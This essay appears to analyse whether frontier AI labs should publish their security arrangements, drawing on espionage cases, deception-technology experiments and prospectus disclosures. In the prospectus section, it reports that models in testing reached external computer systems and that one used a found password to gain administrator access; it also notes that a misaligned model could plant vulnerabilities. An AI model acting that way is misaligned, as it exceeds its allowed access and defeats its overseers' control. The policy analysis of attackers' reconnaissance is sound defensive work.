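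In January 2024 Microsoft reported that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had broken into its systems the previous November by guessing the password of an old test account. The American and British governments identify the group with the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group read the mail of some senior executives and of employees in cybersecurity, legal and other functions. According to Microsoft, the group was initially looking for information about itself. An intruder who reads the security team's mail may find out whether anyone has noticed the intrusion and how much they know. This partly removes the advantage that hidden monitoring gives a defender.

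Microsoft added in March 2024 that the group was using information from the stolen mail to gain, or try to gain, further access, and had reached some source code and internal systems. Microsoft thought the group might be using what it had taken to "accumulate a picture of areas to attack". This is close to a confirmed example of what premise 1 describes, and the victim was one of the world's largest sellers of security products. Reading the mail did not keep the group hidden, though. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January, about seven weeks after it began.

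The intruders in both cases got in without having to defeat the target's best defences, using a contractor's login at OPM and a forgotten test account at Microsoft. AI labs also have contractors and old accounts, and they rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, including Microsoft. Joyce warned that a company that uses a cloud provider relies on the provider's security. An intelligence service might therefore learn a good deal about a lab from a supplier's files without entering the lab's own network. Midnight Blizzard is not known to have done this, as Microsoft's two statements mention no AI lab.

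How much a service would learn from such a break-in depends on where the lab keeps its documents. An intruder who reaches the mail system has most of what premise 1 requires if the mail contains network diagrams and incident reports, but learns much less if the lab keeps its description of how it protects its weights on a few separate machines. Labs do not disclose which arrangement is closer to their own practice.

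### Insiders

Employees learn part of a lab's defences by working there, since they have to know which doors their badges open and which files they may copy. Foreign states have reason to recruit them, and American juries have convicted two men in such cases.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. He had stolen thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology and given it to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, an Indian newspaper. When prosecutors first charged him in 2024, they alleged that he had secretly been working for two Chinese technology companies (US Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). The stolen secrets concerned the chips and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. They might help a thief understand where the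 weights are and how they move, but the case was not about Google's defences.

The other man, Ahmad Abouammo, worked at Twitter. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of what Mint describes as spying for Saudi Arabia. The charges, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, were that he and a colleague had given Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, including critics of the Saudi government. The two verdicts show that employees of large American technology companies have passed secrets to foreign states, although the secret was not a description of the company's security in either case.

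Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and OpenAI determined that someone had installed it around 28 September. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, but no court has yet tried the case. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges he had earlier used a workplace tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of its leaders. If this is true, he was doing reconnaissance from inside, with information that an outsider would have struggled to get.

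The charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the law presumes him innocent. Prosecutors have alleged much more in later filings than they have charged:

- In October they said that he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join a Saudi AI initiative. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, the police arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh.
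- On 23 November they said that his computer held dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, many of them about what may be trade secrets. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) also reported his denial that he was stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

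Yet about a week before Alfozan's bail hearing on 24 November, prosecutors had said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge released him on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence wants a delay.

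The case therefore cannot count as an example of a state learning a lab's defences. Even a conviction on the present charge would prove only unlawful recording. The case does offer some evidence of how quickly a lab notices an insider. OpenAI's staff found the recorder within about two days, but if prosecutors are right about the other recordings, someone had been recording meetings since well before that device was installed. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. This statement does not cover conversations, which can also reveal algorithmic insights.

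Before its shares were listed in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the passage and reports that Anthropic also warned of state-backed actors and competitors putting pressure on staff. Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Anthropic described the false applicants as something that had already happened, and a company can get into legal trouble for telling investors something false. In the quoted sentence, Anthropic doesn't say who sent the applicants or whether it hired any of them.

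Beyond these cases there is only opinion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reported the figure without any evidence for it. Coxon knows how the two labs hire and supervise people, and thinks they vet staff too little, so his opinion is worth more than an outsider's. But a researcher would not normally know the results of counterintelligence investigations. Randy Watt told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He offered this as a rule of thumb, and he has a commercial interest in it because his firm sells security assessments.

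Coxon's figure could be right, but even then it supports premise 1 less than it seems to, because a lab that almost certainly employs a spy may still be unlikely to employ one who knows in detail how it protects its weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 5,000 employees, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^5,000, or about 92 per cent. If only 100 of the employees know in detail how the weights are protected, the chance that at least one of those 100 works for a foreign service is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^100, or about 5 per cent.

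The 5 per cent figure is probably too low, because a real service would try to identify the 100 people and concentrate on them rather than recruit at random. Even a spy among the other 4,900 would learn things like how strictly the lab enforces its rules, and could probably judge its overall security fairly well while knowing little of the technical detail.

### How far the cases support "likely"

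As of late November 2026, no government, court or lab appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a leading lab's weights or security plans. Ding's conviction comes closest, but he was an individual employee, and he stole know-how. American labs and officials also accuse Chinese companies of *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A company can do this through the lab's public service, so it isn't evidence for or against a break-in.

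The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Successful operations may stay undetected, and RAND's experts reported that victims and governments often keep quiet about those they detect, which makes intelligence services look weaker than they are. Failed operations also go unreported, because a service does not announce that it gave up and a target may never notice the attempt, and this makes the services look stronger.

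One cannot simply assume that these two errors cancel out. The following table compares two imaginary worlds, each with 1,000 operations by top-tier services:

| | Operations that succeed | Share of successes that become public | Share of failures that become public | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most operations fail | 200 | 10% | 2% | 20 successes, 16 failures |
| Most operations succeed | 800 | 1% | 5% | 8 successes, 10 failures |

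The public could see more successes than failures even if four out of five operations fail, and more failures than successes even if four out of five succeed. Nobody can estimate the success rate from the known cases without some idea of how often each kind of result becomes public. The OPM, Microsoft and utilities cases show that services can learn a target's defences in more than one way, but not how often they succeed when they try.

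Such cases may not carry over to AI labs, which are much more alert to espionage than OPM was in 2014 and are spending money on counterintelligence. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Reuters figures cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI's hiring rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that some of the Anthropic recruits come from American intelligence agencies and watch the company's own staff. All this should make an insider's work harder than it was at Twitter or Google, though the hiring figures don't show how many spies the new employees have caught.

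The labs have added thousands of employees quickly, and people move often between companies. Keeping the defences secret is also evidently difficult, because journalists have learned a fair amount about them. The Financial Times learned that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need prior approval to visit its Superintelligence Lab. The Wall Street Journal learned what OpenAI tells staff in security training, including that they should wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. Much of this came from people familiar with the companies' arrangements. A top-tier intelligence service that cares about a lab can presumably learn considerably more, because unlike reporters it can intercept communications, break into networks and offer large sums to a source.

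But none of these reports revealed how a lab protects the machines that hold its weights. Far fewer people know about that than about turnstiles. An intelligence service would want this information most, and a lab would try hardest to limit it to a few people and machines.

Premise 1 can therefore fairly be called "likely" when it concerns security posture and the service has given the lab high priority for years. Such a service has three routes to the same knowledge, needs only one of them to work, and can judge a lab's overall strength from partial information. For the technical detail of the best-protected systems, the known cases support "possible" but hardly "likely", since none of them shows a service obtaining such detail from an AI lab. The premise is also weaker for a service that treats the lab as one of a hundred targets. That service may never spend the years of watching that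 Joyce and the Volt Typhoon advisory describe, so it could learn things from a published account that it would not otherwise have made the effort to find out.

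## Whether a stolen account of the defences equals a published one

Premise 2 is that the information a top-tier service gathers itself is about as useful to it as a published account. This needs a separate test because a service can know a lot about a lab's defences and still gain from a published account of them. In the worked example, halving the usefulness of the stolen account nearly doubled the harm from publishing. The comparison below assumes that the lab would publish technical detail, since secrecy about security posture protects much less.

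### How reliable the stolen account is

Spies and intruders collect fragments for an intelligence service, such as a diagram from one team's mail or an employee's recollection of a meeting. The service then has to work out how they fit together and whether they are still true. Some of the documents taken from OPM were outdated, and a thief can't always tell which documents are out of date. A lab could also plant false ones. The service can rely more on an account the lab publishes under its own name, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. Even a short publication may help a lot if it settles which of two conflicting stolen reports is right.

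But published accounts are incomplete too, and they go out of date. If Joyce is right that owners know what they meant to install rather than what is in use, a lab's own account will contain errors that an intruder's does not. A yearly report is on average six months old when someone consults it, but an intruder with lasting access can see the defences as they are this week. The Volt Typhoon hackers kept such access to some networks for at least five years.

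A lab can make both stolen and published accounts out of date sooner by changing its defences. *Honeyquest* (2024), a study of defensive tricks, traces this idea to a 1999 paper by Tirenin and Faatz, who wanted defenders to present "a continually-changing situational picture to the enemy". Frequent changes hurt an intelligence service that stole a manual once much more than one that still has access. A service can therefore rely on a published account more than on a single theft, but probably less than on lasting access.

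### What it costs to find out

Secrecy also forces a service to spend staff and time on a lab that it could have spent on other targets. The best public figures on how thinly an agency spreads its hackers are old, and come from documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013) reports that American intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011. An NSA project called GENIE broke into foreign computers and left software implants in them. Techdirt's *Feds Waged Hundreds Of Cyberattacks On Other Countries*, quoting the Washington Post, reports that GENIE had implants running in 68,975 machines that year but fully exploited only 8,448, about 12 per cent, because it needed people to operate them.

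The Post put GENIE's staff at 1,870. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Computer Network Operations GENIE*, a page of the leaked budget, lists 1,566 positions for 2011 and a request for 1,870 for 2013. On either figure, one of the world's best-funded agencies had far more access than its staff could exploit. A published account of a lab's defences would have freed some of those staff for other work.

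The NSA responded to the shortage by automating. According to the Post, it had introduced a system called TURBINE that could manage "potentially millions of implants". InformationWeek's *NSA Surveillance Infected 50,000 PCs With Malware* also mentions an NSA operator who claimed on LinkedIn that the 14 people he managed had carried out more than 54,000 operations. That is nearly 3,900 each, so most of them must have been brief or largely automatic. Nobody has confirmed the claim, but automation has presumably advanced since then and reduced the staff time needed for reconnaissance.

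The cost also matters less the more a government wants the result. If mapping a lab's defences cost $2 million, it would take a fifth of the $10 million budget RAND gives for an OC4 operation, but only 0.2 per cent of the $1 billion for an OC5 operation. Secrecy may therefore lead a service to drop a routine operation, but the added expense would hardly affect a top-priority one.

### One service or all of them

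An intelligence service that has mapped a lab's defences has good reasons not to tell other services, because sharing could expose its source or help a rival obtain the same model. Publishing the defences would inform all of them at once. Shostack distinguished three markets for security information: public, restricted (where organisations share under agreed rules) and underground. Information moves most easily in the public market.

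Publishing a lab's defences can inform several intelligence services even if the most capable one would probably have learned them anyway. Suppose five top-tier services have chances of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of learning the defences on their own. On average, 1.9 of them would know without publication, so publication would inform another 3.1. Someone who considers only the most capable service would wrongly conclude that publication gives away little.

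However, allied services exchange intelligence, and several services may obtain the account independently. The first theft of the model may also do most of the damage, since the lab cannot take the model back. But a second theft is still harmful, especially if the thief's government would use the model differently or guard it badly. There seems to be no public evidence on how often services share what they know about a company's network, so a lab can't assume that an account stolen by one service will reach all the others.

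### The risk of detection

Secrecy about its defences helps a lab by forcing attackers to learn about them in ways the lab might notice. An attacker can read a published account without alerting the lab, but he might alert it if he scans its network, opens files he has no reason to open or tries to recruit an engineer. The engineer may report the approach, and the security team may learn from an alert that a serious attacker is interested.

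Suppose an intruder without a map needs 20 steps to find the machines that hold the weights, and each step has an independent 2 per cent chance of alerting the lab. The chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. If a published map cuts the 20 steps to five, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent.

An intelligence service can limit the extra risk of detection that secrecy creates by choosing quiet routes, such as a supplier's files or an employee who reads only what his job allows. That risk also depends on how good the lab's monitoring is. If each step had only a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an alert, secrecy would raise the total risk from 0.5 per cent to 2 per cent, which would deter nobody. The lab also has to act on an alert. OPM watched one group of intruders for two months and missed another. Secrecy about the layout of a network therefore helps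 most when the lab already watches the network closely.

Publication would spare the service the risk of being detected while it explores the network, but the service would still risk detection when it enters to take the weights.

### Defences that depend on the attacker's ignorance

Some defences work only while attackers lack certain details. Many detection systems raise an alert when a particular pattern of activity appears. Attackers who know or suspect the pattern will change their attack to avoid it, according to SANS's *Implementer's Guide to Deception Technologies*. Decoys, which are fake machines or files placed among the real ones, seem to have the same weakness. No legitimate user has a reason to touch them, so contact with a decoy is a strong sign of an intruder, but an attacker who can recognise decoys will leave them alone.

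Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who leads research on such deception at the NSA, has tested how much attackers gain from knowing about decoys. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, describes a pilot study of three professional testers, who earn their living by attacking networks with the owners' permission. They took part in four exercises on a working research network, roughly six months apart:

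- In the first exercise, the testers did not know about the decoys. They aimed 83 per cent of their attacks at decoys, which made up only 19 per cent of the machines.
- Before the second, the researchers told them that there were decoys. The testers became more cautious but could not identify them.
- In the third, the researchers told them the same thing when there were no decoys. The testers confidently took some real machines for decoys and never worked out the truth.
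- Before the fourth, the researchers gave them the decoy product's user guide and marketing material. The testers now knew what triggered an alert and avoided detection, but they had to use slower, older methods and stop sending traffic over the network.

The pilot had only one team and no control group, and the testers could learn from one exercise to the next. The Tularosa Study corrected these faults. In it, 139 professional testers each spent a day on identical copies of a simulated network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results of 123 of them. Each tester played a member of a sophisticated hacking group that already had a foothold in the network and wanted to learn as much as possible without endangering later operations.

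The network had 50 real machines. The researchers randomly assigned the testers to four groups. Two of the groups also faced 50 decoys, which responded to scans almost exactly like real machines, but the testers could not break into them. One group with decoys and one without received a warning: "There may be deception on the network."

| Decoys | Warning | Testers analysed | Average detected uses of EternalBlue against real machines | Testers seen taking valuable files |
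|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 0.87 | 2 |

The testers used EternalBlue, an attack on Windows machines, more than any other attack. Those who faced decoys and had received the warning used it least against real machines. They also attacked twice as many decoys as unwarned testers who faced decoys (an average of 3.42 against 1.7), and set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes rather than 21. Some of them apparently looked for the deception. In both groups with decoys, every tester set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes.

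Ferguson-Walter and colleagues concluded that decoys may work better when attackers know about them, contrary to the common view that such tricks must stay hidden. Their evidence that warning attackers made the decoys more effective is weaker than their evidence that it did not ruin them. They made many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones for lack of space, so chance may explain some of the reported differences. The difference in stolen files between the groups with and without decoys narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The warning had no significant effect where there were no decoys.

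The warning may still have helped the testers a little, since only 11 of the warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned ones. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) treats the warned testers as more sceptical and less likely to engage with decoys, but its numbers for scepticism are the modellers' own estimates. If the warned testers did avoid some traps, they don't seem to have used the time they saved to attack more real machines.

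It is harder to say what a top-tier service would do. The testers had one day, while more than half of them normally spend a week or longer on such a job. Nobody was defending the network, and the testers risked nothing by being careless. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) calls the effect of decoys on human attackers outside the laboratory "questionable", because people adapt. In *The Moonraker Study*, another controlled experiment, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, deception kept participants from completing a theft, but none of them knew about the deception beforehand.

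In these experiments, telling attackers that decoys existed did them little good and may have harmed them. The pilot team also learned how the decoys raise alerts, which let it avoid detection but slowed it down. Neither experiment tested giving attackers a list of which machines were decoys, but an attacker with such a list could avoid them. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expected decoys to work less well if attackers knew the product, its configuration and which parts of the network contained them. This matters for premise 2 because a service that hears from an employee that a lab uses decoys learns much less than it would from a published network plan that marks them.

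Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran trials of decoys with 121 organisations and found that only 10 per cent announce that they use them, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*. The NCSC thought the others might be missing an opportunity, because attackers seem less confident when they believe there are decoys. An AI lab could probably say that it uses decoys without losing much, but it should not say where they are or what sets them off.

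### Two labs and one year

Suppose two labs have identical defences, and a top-tier intelligence service has one year to steal either lab's model weights. The open lab publishes its security architecture, including its network layout and the security products it uses, but not its passwords or a list of its decoys. The silent lab publishes nothing about its defences.

| Stage of the operation | Against the open lab | Against the silent lab |
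|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The service reads the account and checks it for errors and recent changes. | The service has to build the same picture from insiders, suppliers' files or an early break-in, and may cause an alert. |
| Preparing tools | It can buy the same products and practise on a copy of the network almost at once. | It builds its copy piece by piece and may practise against a product the lab has replaced. |
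| Breaking in | It needs a password, a software flaw or a recruit. | It needs the same things, but may take longer to learn which ones would work. |
| Reaching the weights | It can take a fairly direct route, though it may still touch a decoy. | It has to explore more machines, so it has more chances to touch one. |
| Taking the weights | It knows about any limit on outgoing data and has planned for it. | It may discover the limit only on arrival and have to start again. |

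A lab that doesn't publish its defences has the largest advantage before the break-in and while the intruders look for the weights. That advantage may be smaller than the table suggests, because a top-tier intelligence service can start one stage before finishing another. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes hackers, social engineers and human agents who can work on the same target at once.

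Invented numbers can illustrate how delay and detection affect the outcome. Suppose the service needs two months to prepare for the open lab and five for the silent one, then makes one attempt a month, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success. Within a year it can make ten attempts on the open lab, which give it a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10), and seven on the silent lab, which give it a 52 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^7). If the extra reconnaissance also has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the operation and ending it, the chance of success against the silent lab falls to about 42 per cent (0.8 × 52).

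| Chance per attempt and time available | Open lab | Silent lab, delay only | Silent lab, delay and detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, one year | 65% | 52% | 42% |
| 10%, two years | 90% | 86% | 69% |
| 30%, one year | 97% | 92% | 73% |

With two years instead of one, the delay reduces the service's chance of success by only 4 percentage points, while the risk of detection reduces it by 17. Detection also matters much more than delay for a more skilful service, with a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt. Patience and skill can make up for lost time, but not for the risk of exposure unless the service is also better at hiding. The calculation assumes that exposure ends the operation, which overstates the benefit of secrecy, since a service can come back later with other people and tools.

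If the open lab published only its security posture, the comparison of stages would hardly change. The service still would not know where the weights were or which products to practise on. Publication might help it decide how many people to assign, but it could probably judge that from partial information anyway. Premise 2 is therefore roughly true of posture. It is plausible for technical detail only if the service already has lasting access to the lab's network or to people who know its defences well.

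## What policymakers, investors and the public lose

An intelligence service with lasting access to a lab doesn't need the lab's publications. Premise 3 is that the lab's other audiences do need them, and premise 4 is that these audiences would make better decisions if they knew more. Each audience makes at least one decision that depends on how well labs protect their models.

| Audience | Decision | What it has to go on |
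|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | Whether to require a security standard or pay for protection | Safety frameworks, private briefings, some intelligence reports, the labs' own requests for help |
| Investors | What a share is worth | Risk warnings in a prospectus, executives' statements, press reports |
| The public | Whether to support training ever more capable models | The same statements, leaks, the accounts of former employees |

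Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that a lab slowed 10 per cent by strict security falls behind its competitors, while the whole country shares the benefit of keeping its secrets. Labs may therefore protect themselves less than the country would want, which is a standard argument for regulation. He also cites an unnamed security expert who thought that, even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal a very advanced model's weights if it made the theft its first priority. On that view, the government would have to do much of the protecting itself. Both arguments depend on how good the labs' security is now, and legislators have little evidence of that beyond the labs' own word.

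The labs' requests for help also lack the detail a government would need to budget for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million were a few lines of code, that people were surely trying to steal them, and that the thieves might be succeeding. He called more help from the US government very important but did not specify what kind, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*.

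Among the public, lab security matters most to people who accept the common argument that the United States must build more capable models quickly to stay ahead of China. Aschenbrenner, who accepts it, points out that a country gains nothing from outspending a rival that can copy the result. People who support building data centres for this reason therefore need to know roughly whether the labs can prevent their models from being stolen. They need this information more than people who oppose further training on other grounds.

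### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but they did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public found out on 4 July 2024, about fifteen months after the staff, when Cade Metz reported the intrusion in the New York Times' *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*.

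According to Metz's sources, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Whether customer information was taken is a sensible test of whether customers need a warning, but it leaves out everyone else whom stolen know-how might affect. The executives may well have been right about the hacker, but OpenAI reached that conclusion without the FBI, which is better placed than a private company to find out whom a hacker works for.

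Policymakers were making decisions about OpenAI in the meantime. Sam Altman, its chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 about how to regulate AI. In July the White House announced that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, had voluntarily committed, among other things, to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. Some officials may have heard about the intrusion privately, though there is no public sign of it. A senator who knew that one person, apparently acting alone, had recently read OpenAI's internal discussions could reasonably have asked whether a voluntary promise was enough.

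OpenAI could have told policymakers, investors and the public that an apparently private individual had reached the staff forum but not the models, without describing how the hacker got in. That fact is informative about OpenAI's security posture because it suggests that the company's protection of its insights had failed against an attacker well below the level of a state operation.

The intrusion also shows that premise 3 is too strong if it means that outsiders can never find out. A newspaper did find out, but it took more than a year and sources willing to break a confidence. The hacker knew about the intrusion before the public did, but nobody has shown that any intelligence service did, so the case is weaker evidence for the comparative claim than it looks.

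### Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI later in 2023. In June 2024, after OpenAI had fired him, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He first showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, most of whom found it helpful. After what he called a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

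Aschenbrenner said that the board then pressed the company's leaders about security, that the leaders were unhappy, and that the human resources department gave him an official warning. He also said that when OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. The stated reason for the dismissal was a leak. He said this referred to a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

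OpenAI disputes much of this. A spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, especially of the 2023 intrusion, which it had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined. The statement quoted in the Times does not mention the warning.

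The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Metz connected the memo with the intrusion of early 2023, but OpenAI had already dealt with that intrusion when Aschenbrenner arrived, so he can hardly have written an internal memo a few weeks before it. Either he meant a second incident, which OpenAI has not described, or somebody has the order of events wrong. An outsider therefore cannot tell how many serious intrusions OpenAI had in 2023, let alone whether its security was as poor as he claimed.

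He had first-hand knowledge, but also a grievance and a thesis to promote. His essays describe labs that can barely fend off amateurs, where thousands of people have access to the most important secrets and there are almost no background checks. OpenAI has an obvious interest in denying this. The board could have commissioned an independent assessment to settle the dispute, and may have done so, but the public got only two incompatible accounts. The essays are also more than two years old, so even if they were accurate when written, they would be a poor guide to the labs' present security.

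The essays contain one example of an outsider making good use of a published fact. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework rated security on its own scale from 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner estimated that a lab would need about 1.5 to stop well-resourced criminals and 4 to have a chance against a top-priority state operation. He read the framework as an admission that the company was at 0, though he suspected that its security was the best of any lab's. His readers could infer, without understanding a network diagram, that the other labs were probably no more secure.

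### Anthropic's prospectus

A company must tell investors about its risks before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Of its 335 pages, 93 list risks (some newspapers counted 94), compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at an investment firm, told the outlet that such filings let people understand the risks before they invest.

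CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned hackers might gain access to its models and other intellectual property, along with financial and user data. The company named nation-states, state-sponsored groups and its own insiders as possible sources of the threat. A reader could have guessed nearly all of this without opening the filing, except that Anthropic had already encountered applicants with false identities. The detailed press accounts of the filing don't mention how often attempts at theft or infiltration succeed, which would have been useful to know.

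Anthropic revealed in its S-1 filing that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports that the passage is on page 52 and that Anthropic added it might halt development again if it found its security insufficient for new capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes another warning that was more specific than usual, that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and a misaligned model could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems.

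| Subject | What an investor could infer | What an investor could not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Anthropic takes states and insiders seriously. | Whether any of them has succeeded, or which of them it expects to stop |
| The delay | Anthropic thought its protection too weak for the next model. | How weak it was, and what level would be enough |
| Future delays | Security can postpone revenue. | What would trigger another delay, and for how long |
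| Code written by AI | Anthropic depends on its models for its own software. | How many flaws they introduce, and how many the company catches |

Anthropic was much more precise about its models' misbehaviour during testing. It reported that four models had reached external computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, and that one had used a password it found to gain administrator access. A company can evidently say in a prospectus how long an incident lasted, how it happened and what resulted when it wants to, at least if the incident is over and the company has corrected the fault.

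Anthropic disclosed more five weeks later, when the shares were already trading. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This may be the delay in the prospectus or an extension of it. He wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei also wrote that the public was entitled to know the company's thinking and actions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

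The disclosed figure of 18,000 faults is hard to use. The systems may have been in a bad state, or Anthropic may have searched them unusually thoroughly, and most of the faults may have been trivial. Amodei thought the figure was representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If he was right, other labs that have not searched presumably still have thousands of such faults. To judge Anthropic's security, an investor would need to know how many of the faults an attacker could have used to get closer to the weights, and whether anyone had done so.

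The shares rose 8 per cent to $99, according to a Financial Times figure cited by HuffPost Greece. One day's price can't show why investors bought, and the essay also contained policy proposals and news about staff. But investors did not punish the company for putting security before speed. This makes the delay somewhat less convincing as proof of sincerity, because a decision is better evidence of what a company believes when it hurts the company, and this one may not have. Anthropic sells itself to business customers partly on its caution, and it was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates at the time, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

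Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic also has to tell investors about some incidents. Under a rule adopted in July 2023 by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, a listed company must report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Microsoft reported the Midnight Blizzard intrusion under this rule in January 2024. The rule would not have covered the OpenAI intrusion, because OpenAI was a private company. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might also judge a theft of know-how immaterial even if it matters a great deal to national security.

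### Microsoft and the telephone carriers

Two Chinese operations against other American companies show more clearly what can happen when the intruders know more than the people they affect.

In May and June 2023 a Chinese group read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. It used a signing key created in 2016 to forge the tokens that Microsoft's mail service uses to recognise its users. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. In an explanation published on 6 September, Microsoft said the group had probably broken into an engineer's account and taken a file, created when a system crashed in 2021, that accidentally contained the key.

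Microsoft had no evidence that the file had contained the key. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated and reported the facts in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that its published explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly. The intruders presumably knew how they had got the key, but for just over six months Microsoft's customers could believe that the company knew too, when it still did not.

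This case supports the comparative claim about as directly as any public case can, because the group that took the key knew something that its victims, the public and even the key's owner did not. It is also a problem for premise 4, because Microsoft published a fairly detailed account that left readers worse informed than silence would have. Customers could not have discovered the error by reading carefully. A board had to question Microsoft's staff, although it had no power to compel them. A lab that published more about its security could unintentionally mislead its readers in the same way.

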